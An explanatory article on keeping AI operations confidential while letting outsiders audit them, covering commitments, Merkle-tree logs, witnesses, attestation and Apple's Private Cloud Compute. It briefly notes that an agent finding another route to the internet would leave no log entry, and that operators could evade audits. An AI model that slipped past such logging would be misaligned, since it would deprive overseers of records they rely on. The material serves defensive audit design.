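# Keeping AI Operations Private and Auditable

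## What has to stay secret, and what has to be checkable?

An AI operation is private and auditable if it runs out of public view but outsiders can still test its operator's claims about it. Banks, hospitals and ministries pass confidential material through AI systems, and the companies that run those systems publish only part of what they do with it. Some of this secrecy protects people, but some could hide misuse, a broken promise or a dangerous fault, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

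The secrets are operational information, meaning whatever an AI system or its operator produces or uses in running the system. This includes users' prompts and the answers they get, the standing instructions that shape those answers, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), logs, rules for spotting abuse, and records of tests and incidents. The parties that handle this information are the developer, who trains the model; the provider, who serves it; the host, who owns the machines it runs on; and the customer, who uses it. One company may hold several of these roles, which leaves fewer parties to keep information from, but also fewer to notice when something goes wrong. An auditor is someone outside the organisation who checks its claims against evidence.

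### Who keeps what from whom

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, South (2025) divides the sensitive data in AI into private training data, proprietary model information and sensitive user input. He also distinguishes between external attackers, who can only send prompts and try to extract training data or weights from the replies, and internal attackers, who are part of the chain of companies that does the computing. An internal attacker might be a provider that wants to read its users' prompts. Passwords and firewalls that keep the public out can't stop such a provider, because it runs the machines.

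Day-to-day operation adds secrets beyond South's three classes.

| Information | Who wants it secret, and from whom | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Customers, from the provider, the host and the public | Personal privacy; business secrets in pasted documents |
| Standing instructions | The company that built the application, from users and competitors | Trade secrets; users who know the instructions can work around them |
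| Model weights | The developer, from hosts, customers and thieves | Often the most valuable property in the chain; a thief can run a stolen copy without its safeguards |
| Monitoring rules | The provider, from people who might abuse the system | Abusers who know what triggers an alarm can stay below it |
| Logs | Provider and customer, from outsiders and most staff | Logs gather prompts, times and account names in one place |
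| Test and incident records | The developer, from attackers, competitors and the press | Unrepaired weaknesses; reputation |

These reasons are not equally good. An incident record can describe a vulnerability that hasn't been fixed, and publishing it would help attackers. The same record may also embarrass the company, and the company decides which motive to cite. Monitoring rules raise a similar difficulty, as do credit-scoring formulas. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) reports the usual defence of keeping those formulas secret, which is that consumers would game a published formula and competitors would copy it. Both may be true, but consumers still have no reason to trust a process they know nothing about.

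Secrecy on both sides can also prevent a test. South gives the example of a testing organisation that keeps its questions private so that nobody can train a model on them, and a developer that keeps its model's weights private. Neither will give its material to the other, so the test can't happen without a third party that both trust, or cryptography that replaces one.

### What others need to check

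*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses the "verifiable claim" as its unit of checking, meaning a falsifiable statement that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments. "We stored none of your prompts in March" is verifiable, at least in principle, while "We take your privacy seriously" is not. Most claims about AI operations answer one of four questions.

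Customers have to be able to check which software ran. A provider may promise to run a program that deletes each prompt after answering it, but the customer sees the answer and not the program.

Users of an AI service need a way to check which model answered them. South mentions one motive for cheating, which is that a service selling access to a large model can save money by running a smaller one. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that, even without cheating, a favourable audit is of little use to a user who cannot confirm that the audited model is the one now in service. They call the general difficulty the edit problem, in which whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell.

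*Did the operator follow its rules?* The rules include its own policies, its contracts and the law. This question covers promises such as zero data retention (not storing a customer's prompts and answers after processing the request) and allowing staff to open conversations only for stated reasons.

*Did the operator report harm?* This is probably the hardest of the four questions to answer, since the evidence is often a lack of reports. If an operator files no incident reports for a year, outsiders can't tell whether there were no incidents or the operator failed to report them.

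Publishing more would help only partly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many safety details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret, and that readers can rarely tell from public material whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. It calls for outside auditors with deep access to non-public information. It also warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the operator changes the model or the software around it. Some important claims can't be verified at all, as the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues acknowledges in a footnote.

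South uses "privacy" in a technical sense, to mean that a system does not leak sensitive information to an attacker. He uses "auditability" to mean that people can follow how a system behaves in use and trace what happened when it does harm. Verifiability, in his terms, is the ability to confirm that a claimed property holds, and it applies to both privacy and auditability. A customer may want to verify that the provider kept a prompt confidential, and an auditor may want to verify that a log is complete rather than rely on the operator's claim that it is.

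### "Trust, but verify"

South opens his thesis with the Russian proverb *doveryai, no proveryai* ("trust, but verify"), which arms control made famous. Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russian culture, taught it to Ronald Reagan in the 1980s, and he repeated it throughout his dealings with the Soviet Union. He used it at the White House on 8 December 1987, when he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. "You repeat that at every meeting," Gorbachev replied, according to the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). Reagan then described how compliance would be verified, including by inspection teams living on each other's territory.

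Each government had to let the other confirm that certain missiles were gone, but neither had to reveal all its military secrets. Applied to AI, the proverb describes the same bargain, in which the operation stays private but outsiders can test specific claims about it. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an inspector who reads a million conversations may take their contents away, while watching a crew destroy a missile does not give an inspector a working missile.

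### Hash, signature, encryption

Many methods for testing a claim without handing over the data rely on three tools, which OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* explains for beginners.

A *hash* turns any digital object, from a one-line message to a whole model, into a single large number. The same object always gives the same number, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Anyone who holds the number can later confirm that a file is unchanged, and the number does not directly reveal the file. However, short or predictable data can be guessed. If a record can only be "yes" or "no", an outsider can hash both words and see which number matches. Designers therefore mix in a secret random number before hashing.

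A *digital signature* shows who vouched for a file. The signer holds a pair of linked keys, one private and one public. The signer's computer hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, which anyone with the public key can check. A signature copied onto a different file fails the check. Someone still has to establish whose public key it is. On the web, certificate authorities do this, and browsers rely on them.

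*Encryption* hides content. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but it can be decrypted only with the matching private key.

Hashes can reveal whether a record was changed, signatures can show who signed it, and encryption limits who can read it. None of them shows whether the record was true when it was written, so a provider can hash, sign and encrypt a false incident report.

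### Four forms of checking

The available checks differ mainly in when they happen and in who gets to see the secret.

A customer's software can refuse to send anything until it has checked evidence about the provider's system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that works this way, with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the standing instructions. The evidence is an attestation, a statement signed by hardware that identifies the software running in an enclave (a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter). Proof can also accompany an answer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines when an employer could confirm that valid evidence supports an AI system's claim without seeing the medical records behind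 it. The method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secret data.

An operator can keep a record secret and still prevent later changes to it by publishing a commitment, a value that lets others check that the record is unaltered when the operator eventually opens it. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider publishes a hash of its secret model at launch, then keeps a small committed record of each computation while serving users. An auditor sends queries that look like ordinary traffic and afterwards demands proof that the answers are consistent with the committed model. The provider cannot tell in advance which queries are tests, so it risks being caught if it substitutes a cheaper model. The records take about 1 KB per token (a word or piece of a word), and the provider can delete them after a set time if nobody requests an audit.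 Committing to a record does not, however, stop an operator from leaving things out of it in the first place.

**Inspection by an admitted auditor.** A person, or a program acting for one, examines the private material directly. The 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to model internals, training processes and governance records, and let them interview staff. Only a few team members would see the most sensitive items, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board would get the full report and the public a redacted one. An embedded evaluator goes further, working inside the company for a period with some of the access its staff have. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) instead tightly restricts what the outsider can learn. An AI auditor runs in an enclave with the private data, and the outsider may ask it only a limited number of true-or-false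 questions, such as whether a codebase implements the system that a paper describes. Twenty answers carry at most 20 bits of information, far too little to reconstruct a codebase. But the outsider has to rely on the AI auditor's judgement, which attestation does not verify.

**Opening records in an emergency.** Sometimes an agent is doing damage and the operator can't respond without reading what it was told. But if the operator can open records silently, users have no privacy. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system for protected virtual machines. CORDE is meant for a broader set of disclosures, including routine safety monitoring and failure diagnosis, but its rule fits emergencies well. User data may leave the virtual machine only after the system has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the stated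 reason in a tamper-evident log that the user can read. This added about 0.5% to the time a task took on a benchmark of agent tasks. Users can learn about a disclosure and the reason given for it, but the log doesn't let them refuse it.

### Structured transparency in one bank

Choosing among these forms requires a plan for who may learn what. Trask and colleagues say a system has *structured transparency* to the extent that it enforces set rules about who can know something, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. Their examples include the secret ballot, which produces a public count without revealing how anyone voted, and the bomb-sniffing dog, which checks a bag for explosives without showing anyone its contents.

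"Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" describes three problems with ordinary disclosure. Whoever receives a copy of information controls it from then on (the copy problem). The useful fact usually comes attached to others, as when a driver's licence that proves a person's age also shows an address (the bundling problem). Appointing a trusted overseer helps with both, but the overseer then knows everything and also needs watching (the recursive oversight problem). The paper proposes a remedy with five parts and illustrates them with a letter: input privacy is the envelope, output privacy is what the writer leaves out, input verification is the signature, output verification is the wax seal, and flow governance is a safe that only the recipient can open.

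Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI agent that answers questions about accounts, disputes charges and starts payments. An outside provider runs the agent, which handles 1,000,000 requests a month. The bank wants to keep its customers' data private from the provider, and the provider wants to keep its model weights and monitoring rules secret from the bank. An auditor, acting for the bank's supervisor, wants to know whether the agent follows the rules on payments and treats customers fairly.

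*Input privacy* means that neither the provider's staff nor the host's can read a request while the provider's machines process it. Enclaves can provide this, as can homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. South notes that homomorphic encryption can be orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing.

*Output privacy* concerns what people can work out from the results. Suppose a provider receives a running count of customers who have mentioned gambling debts to the agent, and the count drops from 212 to 211 when one customer closes her account. Anyone who knows she left can infer that she had mentioned gambling debts, even without seeing her conversations. Differential privacy, the main technical remedy, adds a measured amount of random noise to such figures, which strictly limits how much they can reveal about any one person.

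*Input verification* establishes where the material came from. A signature on each payment request shows the provider that the request really came through the bank. The auditor's bigger worry is that if the bank chooses which 3,000 conversations to hand over, the sample will mostly reflect the bank's selection. The bank can prevent this by publishing commitments to all 1,000,000 records before anyone knows which ones the auditor will draw. This works only if the bank left no records out of the commitments.

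*Output verification* establishes that the approved model produced the answers and that the auditor's test ran as written on the records it was meant to cover. The second point matters because a random sample can easily miss rare faults. If the agent breaks a payment rule once in 1,000 requests, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one violation. If it breaks the rule ten times in a month of a million requests, the chance falls to about 3%. Rare faults therefore call for a test over all the records, but no human auditor will read a million conversations, and the customers wouldn't want one to. Trask and colleagues see the main promise of these tools as letting an auditor run a targeted test over data that stay hidden, learn only the result, and still know that the test ran correctly.

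*Flow governance* determines who can change these arrangements. If the provider alone can switch off the encryption or add a recipient for the data, the other four parts last only as long as the provider wishes. Cryptography can divide that power among several key-holders. OpenMined describes some schemes that need every key-holder's approval and others that need only a set share of them. The bank, the provider and the auditor might each hold a key, with any two able to open a record in an emergency. Requiring all three would guard better against collusion, but one unreachable key-holder could then keep the record closed when it was urgently needed.

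The parts conflict with each other. Trask and colleagues accept that verification often reduces privacy, and that nobody can truly solve the copy problem, only reduce its harm. They also observe that the tools enforce whatever flow their designers choose, good or bad, and that an "ideal" flow always raises the question of whom it is ideal for. The bank's customers, for example, hold no key in the arrangement just described.

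## How can a log be private and still impossible to rewrite?

An auditor who opens one of the bank's March records in June wants to know that nobody has edited it since. The records sit on the bank's own servers, so the bank could change any of them before the auditor arrives. Publishing them all in March would prevent this, but it would also expose the customers. The bank can instead publish a commitment, a single short value that covers the whole month's log.

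The web already relies on logs of this kind. Certificate authorities vouch for websites by signing certificates, and a careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate for a bank's website to a thief. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public, append-only logs, where domain owners can look for certificates they never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the logs only help the people affected by a bad certificate detect it and do not prevent it from being issued. The method now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which adapts it to the actions of AI agents. Apple keeps a similar log of the software on its private AI servers.

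Certificates are public documents, so these logs can hold them in full. A log of bank conversations needs an extra step at the start.

### From a private record to a public root

A plain hash does not hide a yes-or-no field, such as whether an employee approved a payment, because outsiders can hash both answers and see which one matches. Longer fields such as eight-digit account numbers are hardly safer, because a laptop can hash all 100 million possible values within minutes.

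The bank therefore draws a random 32-byte number, called a salt, for each entry and hashes the salt and the record together. An outsider has to guess the salt as well as the record, and there are 2^256 possible salts. Each entry needs its own salt because the bank has to reveal the salt when it opens an entry. If the whole month shared one salt, opening the first entry would let everyone start guessing the rest.

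Next the bank hashes the entries' hashes together in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. With a salt added, the rules that Laurie and colleagues specify are:

```
entry hash = HASH(0x00 || salt || record)
inner hash = HASH(0x01 || left || right)
```

The two bars mean "joined to". The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off an inner hash as an entry. The bank signs the root, together with the time and the number of entries, and publishes it. For seven entries the tree looks like this:

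```
               root
            /        \
          P            Q
        /   \        /   \
      M      N      O     h7
     / \    / \    / \
   h1  h2 h3  h4 h5  h6
```

To open entry 4, the bank gives the auditor the record, its salt and three hashes: h3, M and Q. The auditor computes h4 from the record and the salt, then combines h3 and h4 into N, M and N into P, and P and Q into the root. If the result equals the published root, entry 4 was in the log and nobody has changed it since. This is an inclusion proof. The auditor sees hashes that depend on the other six entries but can't recover their contents.

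Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty hashes are enough for a log of 1,048,576 entries, so the bank can prove that an entry was among its 1,000,000 for the month with 640 bytes, at 32 bytes per hash. The proofs for an auditor's sample of 3,000 conversations total less than 2 MB.

Publishing the root still reveals how busy the agent was, through the number of entries, and publishing roots often also reveals when it was busy. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) generalise Certificate Transparency to signed statements about software and other products in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. They let an issuer register only the hash of a sensitive statement, but warn that someone who compares the log with neighbouring systems may still learn the order in which the issuer built and signed things.

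### One log for everybody

If the bank publishes a root every hour, it has to show with a consistency proof that each new log contains the previous one unchanged. Suppose it published a root, the hash of M and h3, when the log held only entries 1 to 3. To link that root to the seven-entry tree, the bank gives the auditor h3, h4, M and Q. The auditor rebuilds the old root from M and h3, and then the new root from all four. Both calculations use the same M and h3, so the first three entries must be the same in both logs. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

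The bank could still keep two logs. It could show one with an embarrassing entry to the customer who remembers the event, and one without that entry to the auditor. Both logs would follow the rules for adding entries and pass every test above. Laurie and colleagues concede that an operator can defeat their checks by showing different people different versions of a log, so users must treat the log as a trusted third party.

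The usual solution is to use witnesses. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* from transparency.dev explains that a witness stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The auditor accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If eight of 15 must sign, any two accepted roots have at least one witness in common, and an honest witness would not sign two conflicting roots. Witnesses don't look at a log's contents, so the bank can use them without showing them any records.

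A witness's signature means only that nobody has presented a second version to that witness, according to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that designs logs holding only signed checksums and a little metadata. If a customer and an auditor rely on entirely different witnesses, the log's operator could show each group its own tree without anyone noticing, according to another message on the list. Independent witnesses are also scarce. transparency.dev counted 15 of its dedicated witness devices with trusted custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, operated the network and staked its reputation on it.

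The bank could also write its roots to a public blockchain, where everyone reads the same value. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) do this for records of AI agents' actions in *Agent Flight Recorder*. They forged ten versions of a 10,000-event log, each branching off at a different point. Their checker detected all ten forgeries with the blockchain but none without it, because each version was consistent with itself.

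They put the price per 100,000 events at $2.30 on a secondary network, with one root for every 100 events, and at $6,885 on Ethereum. The bank's month would cost about $23 on the secondary network or nearly $69,000 on Ethereum, though these fees fluctuate. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the expense makes sense when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party beforehand. Even then, someone has to tell the checker which blockchain account belongs to the bank.

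### Logging AI answers and agent actions

The Agent Flight Recorder creates an entry for each step an agent takes. The entry records the action the model proposed, which safety rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran, what changed, and which documents, code and other agents were involved. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because logging it raises privacy concerns and may breach providers' contracts.

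In the paper's results table, the system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. It therefore adds roughly half the amount given in the abstract, which presents the totals as additions. Based on the table, a month of the bank's events would take up half a gigabyte and perhaps six minutes of computing, mostly to sign blockchain transactions. The measurements come mainly from synthetic workloads, with a check on 38 real events.

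*AuditWeave* (2026) reports a higher ratio, with tamper-evident recording taking 93 times as long as ordinary recording. But one processor core handled about 44,600 events a second, and a single call to a model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the slowdown is probably not what keeps operators from building such logs.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to log a model's answers so that others can check them by rerunning the requests. The operator signs a receipt containing a hash of the request, a hash of the output and the model's identifier, and publishes it with a pointer to an encrypted copy of the request and output. For a fixed period, anyone may dispute the answer. If someone does, a group of verifiers decrypts the copy inside enclaves, runs the request again and compares the two outputs byte for byte. An operator that gave a false answer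 loses money it had deposited.

This works only if the model produces exactly the same output every time, which ordinary AI services don't guarantee. EigenAI fixes the software versions, the random seed and the order in which the chip adds numbers. In its developers' own tests, 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100 chips matched exactly, and answers took about 1.8% longer. Runs on the older A100 never matched those on the H100, so the verifiers need the same kind of chip as the operator.

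EigenAI's privacy looks weaker than its developers claim. They describe plain hashes and mention no salt, so an outsider could guess a one-word output such as "approve" and check it against the hash. They also say the operator never sees the plaintext, but the operator runs the model on it, and their design requires enclaves only for the verifiers.

### False entries and missing entries

South wants an audit trail to be accurate and complete, but a Merkle tree guarantees neither. Birkholz and colleagues note that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. An intruder who takes over the recording machine can write false entries from then on, so Bindschaedler and colleagues promise to protect only the entries made before the break-in. EigenAI's verifiers can expose a false output by repeating the calculation, but this method can't check a human decision, such as a clerk's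 approval of a payment.

Events that were never logged are harder to catch because they leave no hash to check. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

One partial remedy is to send all traffic through a gateway that records each request before passing it on. *Mandato* (2026), a design for holding AI agents to digitally signed permissions, includes a plan for testing such a gateway. Testers would deliberately disrupt it, count the calls that arrive at the other end, and treat any call missing from the log as a defect. The bank could similarly compare the number of requests in its log with the number on the provider's invoice.

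A gateway records only what passes through it. If a provider's engineer queries the model directly, or an agent finds another route to the internet, the log will have no entry for that activity. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in an enclave, so that attestation could show that the operator had not tampered with the recording software. They leave this to future work and accept that it wouldn't rule out every side channel.

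Sequence numbers help auditors detect later deletions. If the log holds requests 4,711 and 4,713, the auditor can ask what happened to 4,712. But an operator that issues its own numbers can drop an event before publishing the root and renumber the rest. The Agent Flight Recorder has the same gap, since an event that never reaches the recorder gets no number.

Receipts place some of the evidence outside the operator's control. When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which serves as a promise to add the certificate within a set time. If the certificate is still missing after that, whoever holds the timestamp has signed proof of the log's failure. The bank could similarly give its customers a receipt for every request. Each receipt would have to survive a crash on the bank's side. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies the narrower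 problem of when a system can safely confirm that it has stored a decision, and whether the record can be recovered afterwards.

Receipts work only if someone keeps and checks them. A clerk who reads a conversation without permission won't send the customer a receipt, and the bank could also refuse to issue receipts. Certificate authorities can't refuse as easily, because browsers such as Chrome and Safari help enforce logging, according to transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*. A payment system could likewise reject any order from the agent without a receipt. Ordinary advice is harder to control this way, since the customer can act on an answer whether or not the bank logged it.

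### Deleting from a permanent log

When a customer closes her account, she may ask the bank to erase her conversations. The bank can destroy the records and their salts but leave her hashes in the tree, because without them the remaining entries would no longer produce the published root. Without the salts, someone who guesses exactly what she wrote can't confirm the guess. Auditors can still check every other entry. If copies of the records are encrypted, destroying the key makes those copies unreadable too.

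Certificate Transparency has no such provision, because its entries are public. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, a vendor's blog post, warns customers of DigiCert, a certificate company, that they won't be able to opt out of logging from June 2026, and that the names of internal systems on their certificates will stay public permanently.

The Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. The operator can therefore let an auditor read only three events out of a thousand. But deleting an event's key does not make the event unreadable while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can recompute the event's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy or re-encrypt the batch key. However, the master secret could regenerate the batch key in the same way. Using a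 separate random key for each event would avoid the problem, and a million 32-byte keys take up only 32 MB.

The Agent Flight Recorder also hashes the unencrypted content, apparently without a salt, so someone could still guess a short entry and check the guess against the hash after the entry's key was destroyed. The time and the name of the tool stay readable even without the key. EigenAI encrypts everyone's requests to a shared key that it replaces periodically, so destroying an old key would make every user's records from that period unreadable.

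Deleting data but leaving its hash may not legally count as erasure. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone could link the remaining metadata to a person. The EU's AI Act, meanwhile, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

A dishonest bank can also use erasure as an excuse. If the auditor picks an entry the bank wants to hide, the bank can claim that it destroyed the salt at the customer's request. If the bank logged each deletion as a new entry, with a salted hash of the customer's signed request, the auditor could count the deletions and ask to see the requests. But those requests also identify the customer, who may want them erased too.

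## How can a user check what happens to a private request?

A log lets the bank's auditor check a request after the provider has handled it. A customer about to type her account number needs evidence before she sends it, because she can't take the message back once the provider's machines have read it. Encrypting the message on its way to the data centre only partly protects it, since the model has to read the text to reply.

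Homomorphic encryption would avoid this, but it is far too slow for AI models, so companies have turned to confidential computing. The model reads the plain text inside an enclave, which the host supposedly cannot access, and the user's device receives evidence about the enclave's software before it sends anything. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review of Google's private AI service for the security firm NCC Group, concludes that users must trust whoever makes the AI hardware for the foreseeable future.

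### From switching on to sending

Suppose the provider runs the bank's agent in an enclave. When the machine starts, a small program built into the chip hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the software that serves the model. The chip combines the hashes into one running value:

```
new value = HASH(old value || hash of the next program)
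```

In a process called measured boot, a computer records the software it loads in a value that programs can add to but can't reset, so a malicious program can't erase the trace of its own loading. Some chipmakers measure a whole virtual machine at once, but the result serves the same purpose.

The enclave also creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key secret. The chip then signs a short report, called the attestation, containing the final value and the enclave's public key. A certificate from the chipmaker shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, much as a certificate authority vouches for a website.

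The customer's phone checks the certificate and the signature, then looks for the value in a list of approved software. If it finds a match, it encrypts the request to the public key in the report. Otherwise it sends nothing. If the provider adds one line of code to save a copy of each prompt, the value changes, and the altered machine will never receive a request it can decrypt.

The enclave's key has to be inside the signed report. If it came separately, a dishonest host could pass along a genuine report from a secure machine but attach its own key. The phone would then encrypt the customer's message with the host's key, and the host could read it.

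The list of approved software also needs protection. A provider that could change it secretly might approve a spying version for one customer for an hour. If the list is a transparency log and the phone accepts only software listed there, the provider can still approve a spying version, but doing so leaves a public entry.

### One request to Apple's servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is the best-documented service of this kind. It handles requests too demanding for the model on a user's iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five design requirements: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability and verifiable transparency.

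Say a woman asks her iPhone to draft a reply to a letter from her oncologist. The phone builds a request from the prompt, the name of the model it needs and some settings. It leaves her identity out of the information that Apple's equipment uses to route the request, and attaches a single-use credential to show that the request comes from a legitimate device. Apple signs these credentials "blind", roughly like signing a slip of paper through a sealed envelope, so it can recognise its signature later but can't tell whom it signed for.

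The request travels through a relay run by another company, which sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Apple's servers receive the request without the address. A load balancer, which spreads work across the data centre, then offers the phone a small group of servers that are likely to be free. The phone checks their attestations and encrypts the request only to servers whose measurements match a release in Apple's public log. The load balancer never holds a key that can decrypt the request.

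These steps are meant to achieve *non-targetability*, which means that an attacker who wants one person's data should have to attack the whole system, and that is much more likely to be noticed. Apple gives no figures, but suppose the service has 10,000 servers, a phone encrypts each request to 20 of them, and an attacker controls one server. That server could decrypt about 0.2% of requests. Someone who sends 100 requests would have about an 18% chance of exposing at least one, though the attacker couldn't choose her in advance. The text of an exposed request may also identify her, as a letter from an oncologist probably would.

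Once the request reaches a server, *stateless computation* means that the server uses the data only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards. The software deletes the request when it has sent the reply. As a second safeguard, the server's Secure Enclave creates new random disk keys at every restart and doesn't save the old ones, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. (Despite its name, the Secure Enclave is a separate security processor, and the model doesn't run in it. Apple's original design protects the entire server.)

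Apple's requirement of *no privileged runtime access* prevents its engineers from using remote command lines or debugging tools on the servers, even during an outage. The servers also have no general-purpose log, and can send out only the types of measurement and error report that Apple specified and reviewed beforehand. This must make faults harder to diagnose, but it removes a common way for data to leak. Apple gives the example of an administrator who rushes to back up a failing server and accidentally copies users' data.

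*Enforceable guarantees* means that the technology has to impose these limits, regardless of the company's policy. Apple therefore keeps equipment it can't fully analyse, such as the load balancers, from being able to decrypt a request.

### What outsiders can inspect

The fifth requirement, *verifiable transparency*, lets outsiders test the other four. Apple records the measurements of all the code on its servers in an append-only public log and publishes the software for inspection. Each log entry commits Apple to a specific version, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the entry to publish that version, so a phone may rely for almost three months on software that no outsider has read.

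Researchers can also run a lightly modified copy of the server software on an ordinary Mac with 16 GB of memory, using a research environment described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. They can check the log's consistency, send requests to a demonstration model, and alter the software to see what breaks. Apple has released source code for some of the most important parts, including the code that creates and checks attestations and the filter on outgoing logs. For the rest, researchers must study compiled programs, which take far longer to understand.

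Apple opened the system to researchers so that they would find flaws, and it pays for the flaws they find. Its published rewards ran up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with full privileges, and $250,000 for remote access to a user's request data. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, had received $150,000 for a flaw that let him divert data connected with AI requests from a server to his own machine. A user's phone can't detect a mistake in the approved release, because it only checks whether a server matches that release.

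Soon after the announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published *PCC* (2024), which called the design far better than many existing ones, though not flawless. The firm had been demonstrating attacks on machine-learning software since 2021, including one that swaps a model's weights as the model loads. A measurement that covered only the operating system would not detect such a swap. Apple says it protects its model files the same way it protects its code.

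Apple also commissions quarterly audit reports on how it sets up, verifies and protects the servers. These cover whether staff follow the procedures in the data centre, which researchers with a Mac can't see. The auditor expresses no opinion on Apple's AI services themselves.

### Apple's software on Google's machines

Until June 2026, Apple designed the chips, built the servers and owned the buildings. Apple remains the provider, but it now runs some requests on Google Cloud machines that use NVIDIA's AI chips and Intel's processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these machines handle the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software.

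Intel's and NVIDIA's confidential-computing features protect the data while the machines process it, and Google's Titan chip checks that each machine starts properly. In ordinary confidential computing, the customer verifies the software inside the protected virtual machine and treats everything around it as potentially hostile. Apple doesn't think the barrier around the virtual machine is strong enough to rely on alone, partly because of side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from signs such as timing, so it wants the surrounding software to be open to checking too. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Apple and Google built an open-source version of that software for this purpose.

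Apple inspects its own servers before they leave the factory. It takes high-resolution images of the components, seals the case, switches on a tamper sensor and checks everything again on arrival, with an observer from outside the company. It can't inspect Google's servers at the factory, so it keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware that belongs to the service. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), the ledger tracks every physical component independently of Google's own attestation.

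The ledger can expose a machine that was never admitted to the service, but it can't show that an admitted machine hasn't changed since Apple listed it. Apple also didn't say in its announcement whether outsiders would be able to read the ledger.

For components that could leak users' data, Apple also requires attestations to rest on at least two independent vendors. InfoQ points out that an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA or Google could not break the attestation chain. This improves protection against a careless or dishonest vendor. It probably helps less against the host, because all the vendors' chips sit in the same building.

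Outside checking has lagged behind the service. Apple said that the Google Cloud machines would gain the full set of protections gradually over the summer, and that research tools and access to live servers would follow. Its latest quarterly audit covers the year to 30 April 2026, before the extension to Google Cloud. ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' published documents, captured the table of contents of Apple's security guide by August, and it listed no chapter about Google Cloud. InfoQ expected an updated guide later in the year.

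In the Apple forum thread *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked how anyone could tell where a particular request had run, and whether the promise that even Apple can't reach the data holds on every vendor's hardware. A hospital that has to keep patients' data in one country would need to know where its requests ran, but a matching software measurement doesn't show where the building is.

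Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, suspects that Apple moved because it needed Google's computing capacity and then had to protect its reputation for privacy. He also asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that Apple would have fought. If the design works, Google has no past conversations to hand over, but a demand to intercept future ones would be a harder test. Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so changing the software would require Apple's cooperation and leave an entry in the log. Google could still try to tamper with the machines themselves. InfoQ goes too far when it calls the arrangement cryptographic proof that no operator can reach the data at any point, because the cryptography depends on hardware that someone could attack.

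### Other companies' designs

At a conference in June 2026, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, proposed a four-level scale for comparing such services, which Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) summarises. At Level 0, users rely mainly on the provider's policies. Level 1 adds a sealed environment with measured boot and tamper-resistant logs, and Level 2 adds public verification and protection against singling out one user. Level 3 also defends against side channels and compromised hardware supply chains. Apple wrote the scale and places its own service at the top, but the distinctions are useful, particularly between operators that check their own machines and those that let users check them.

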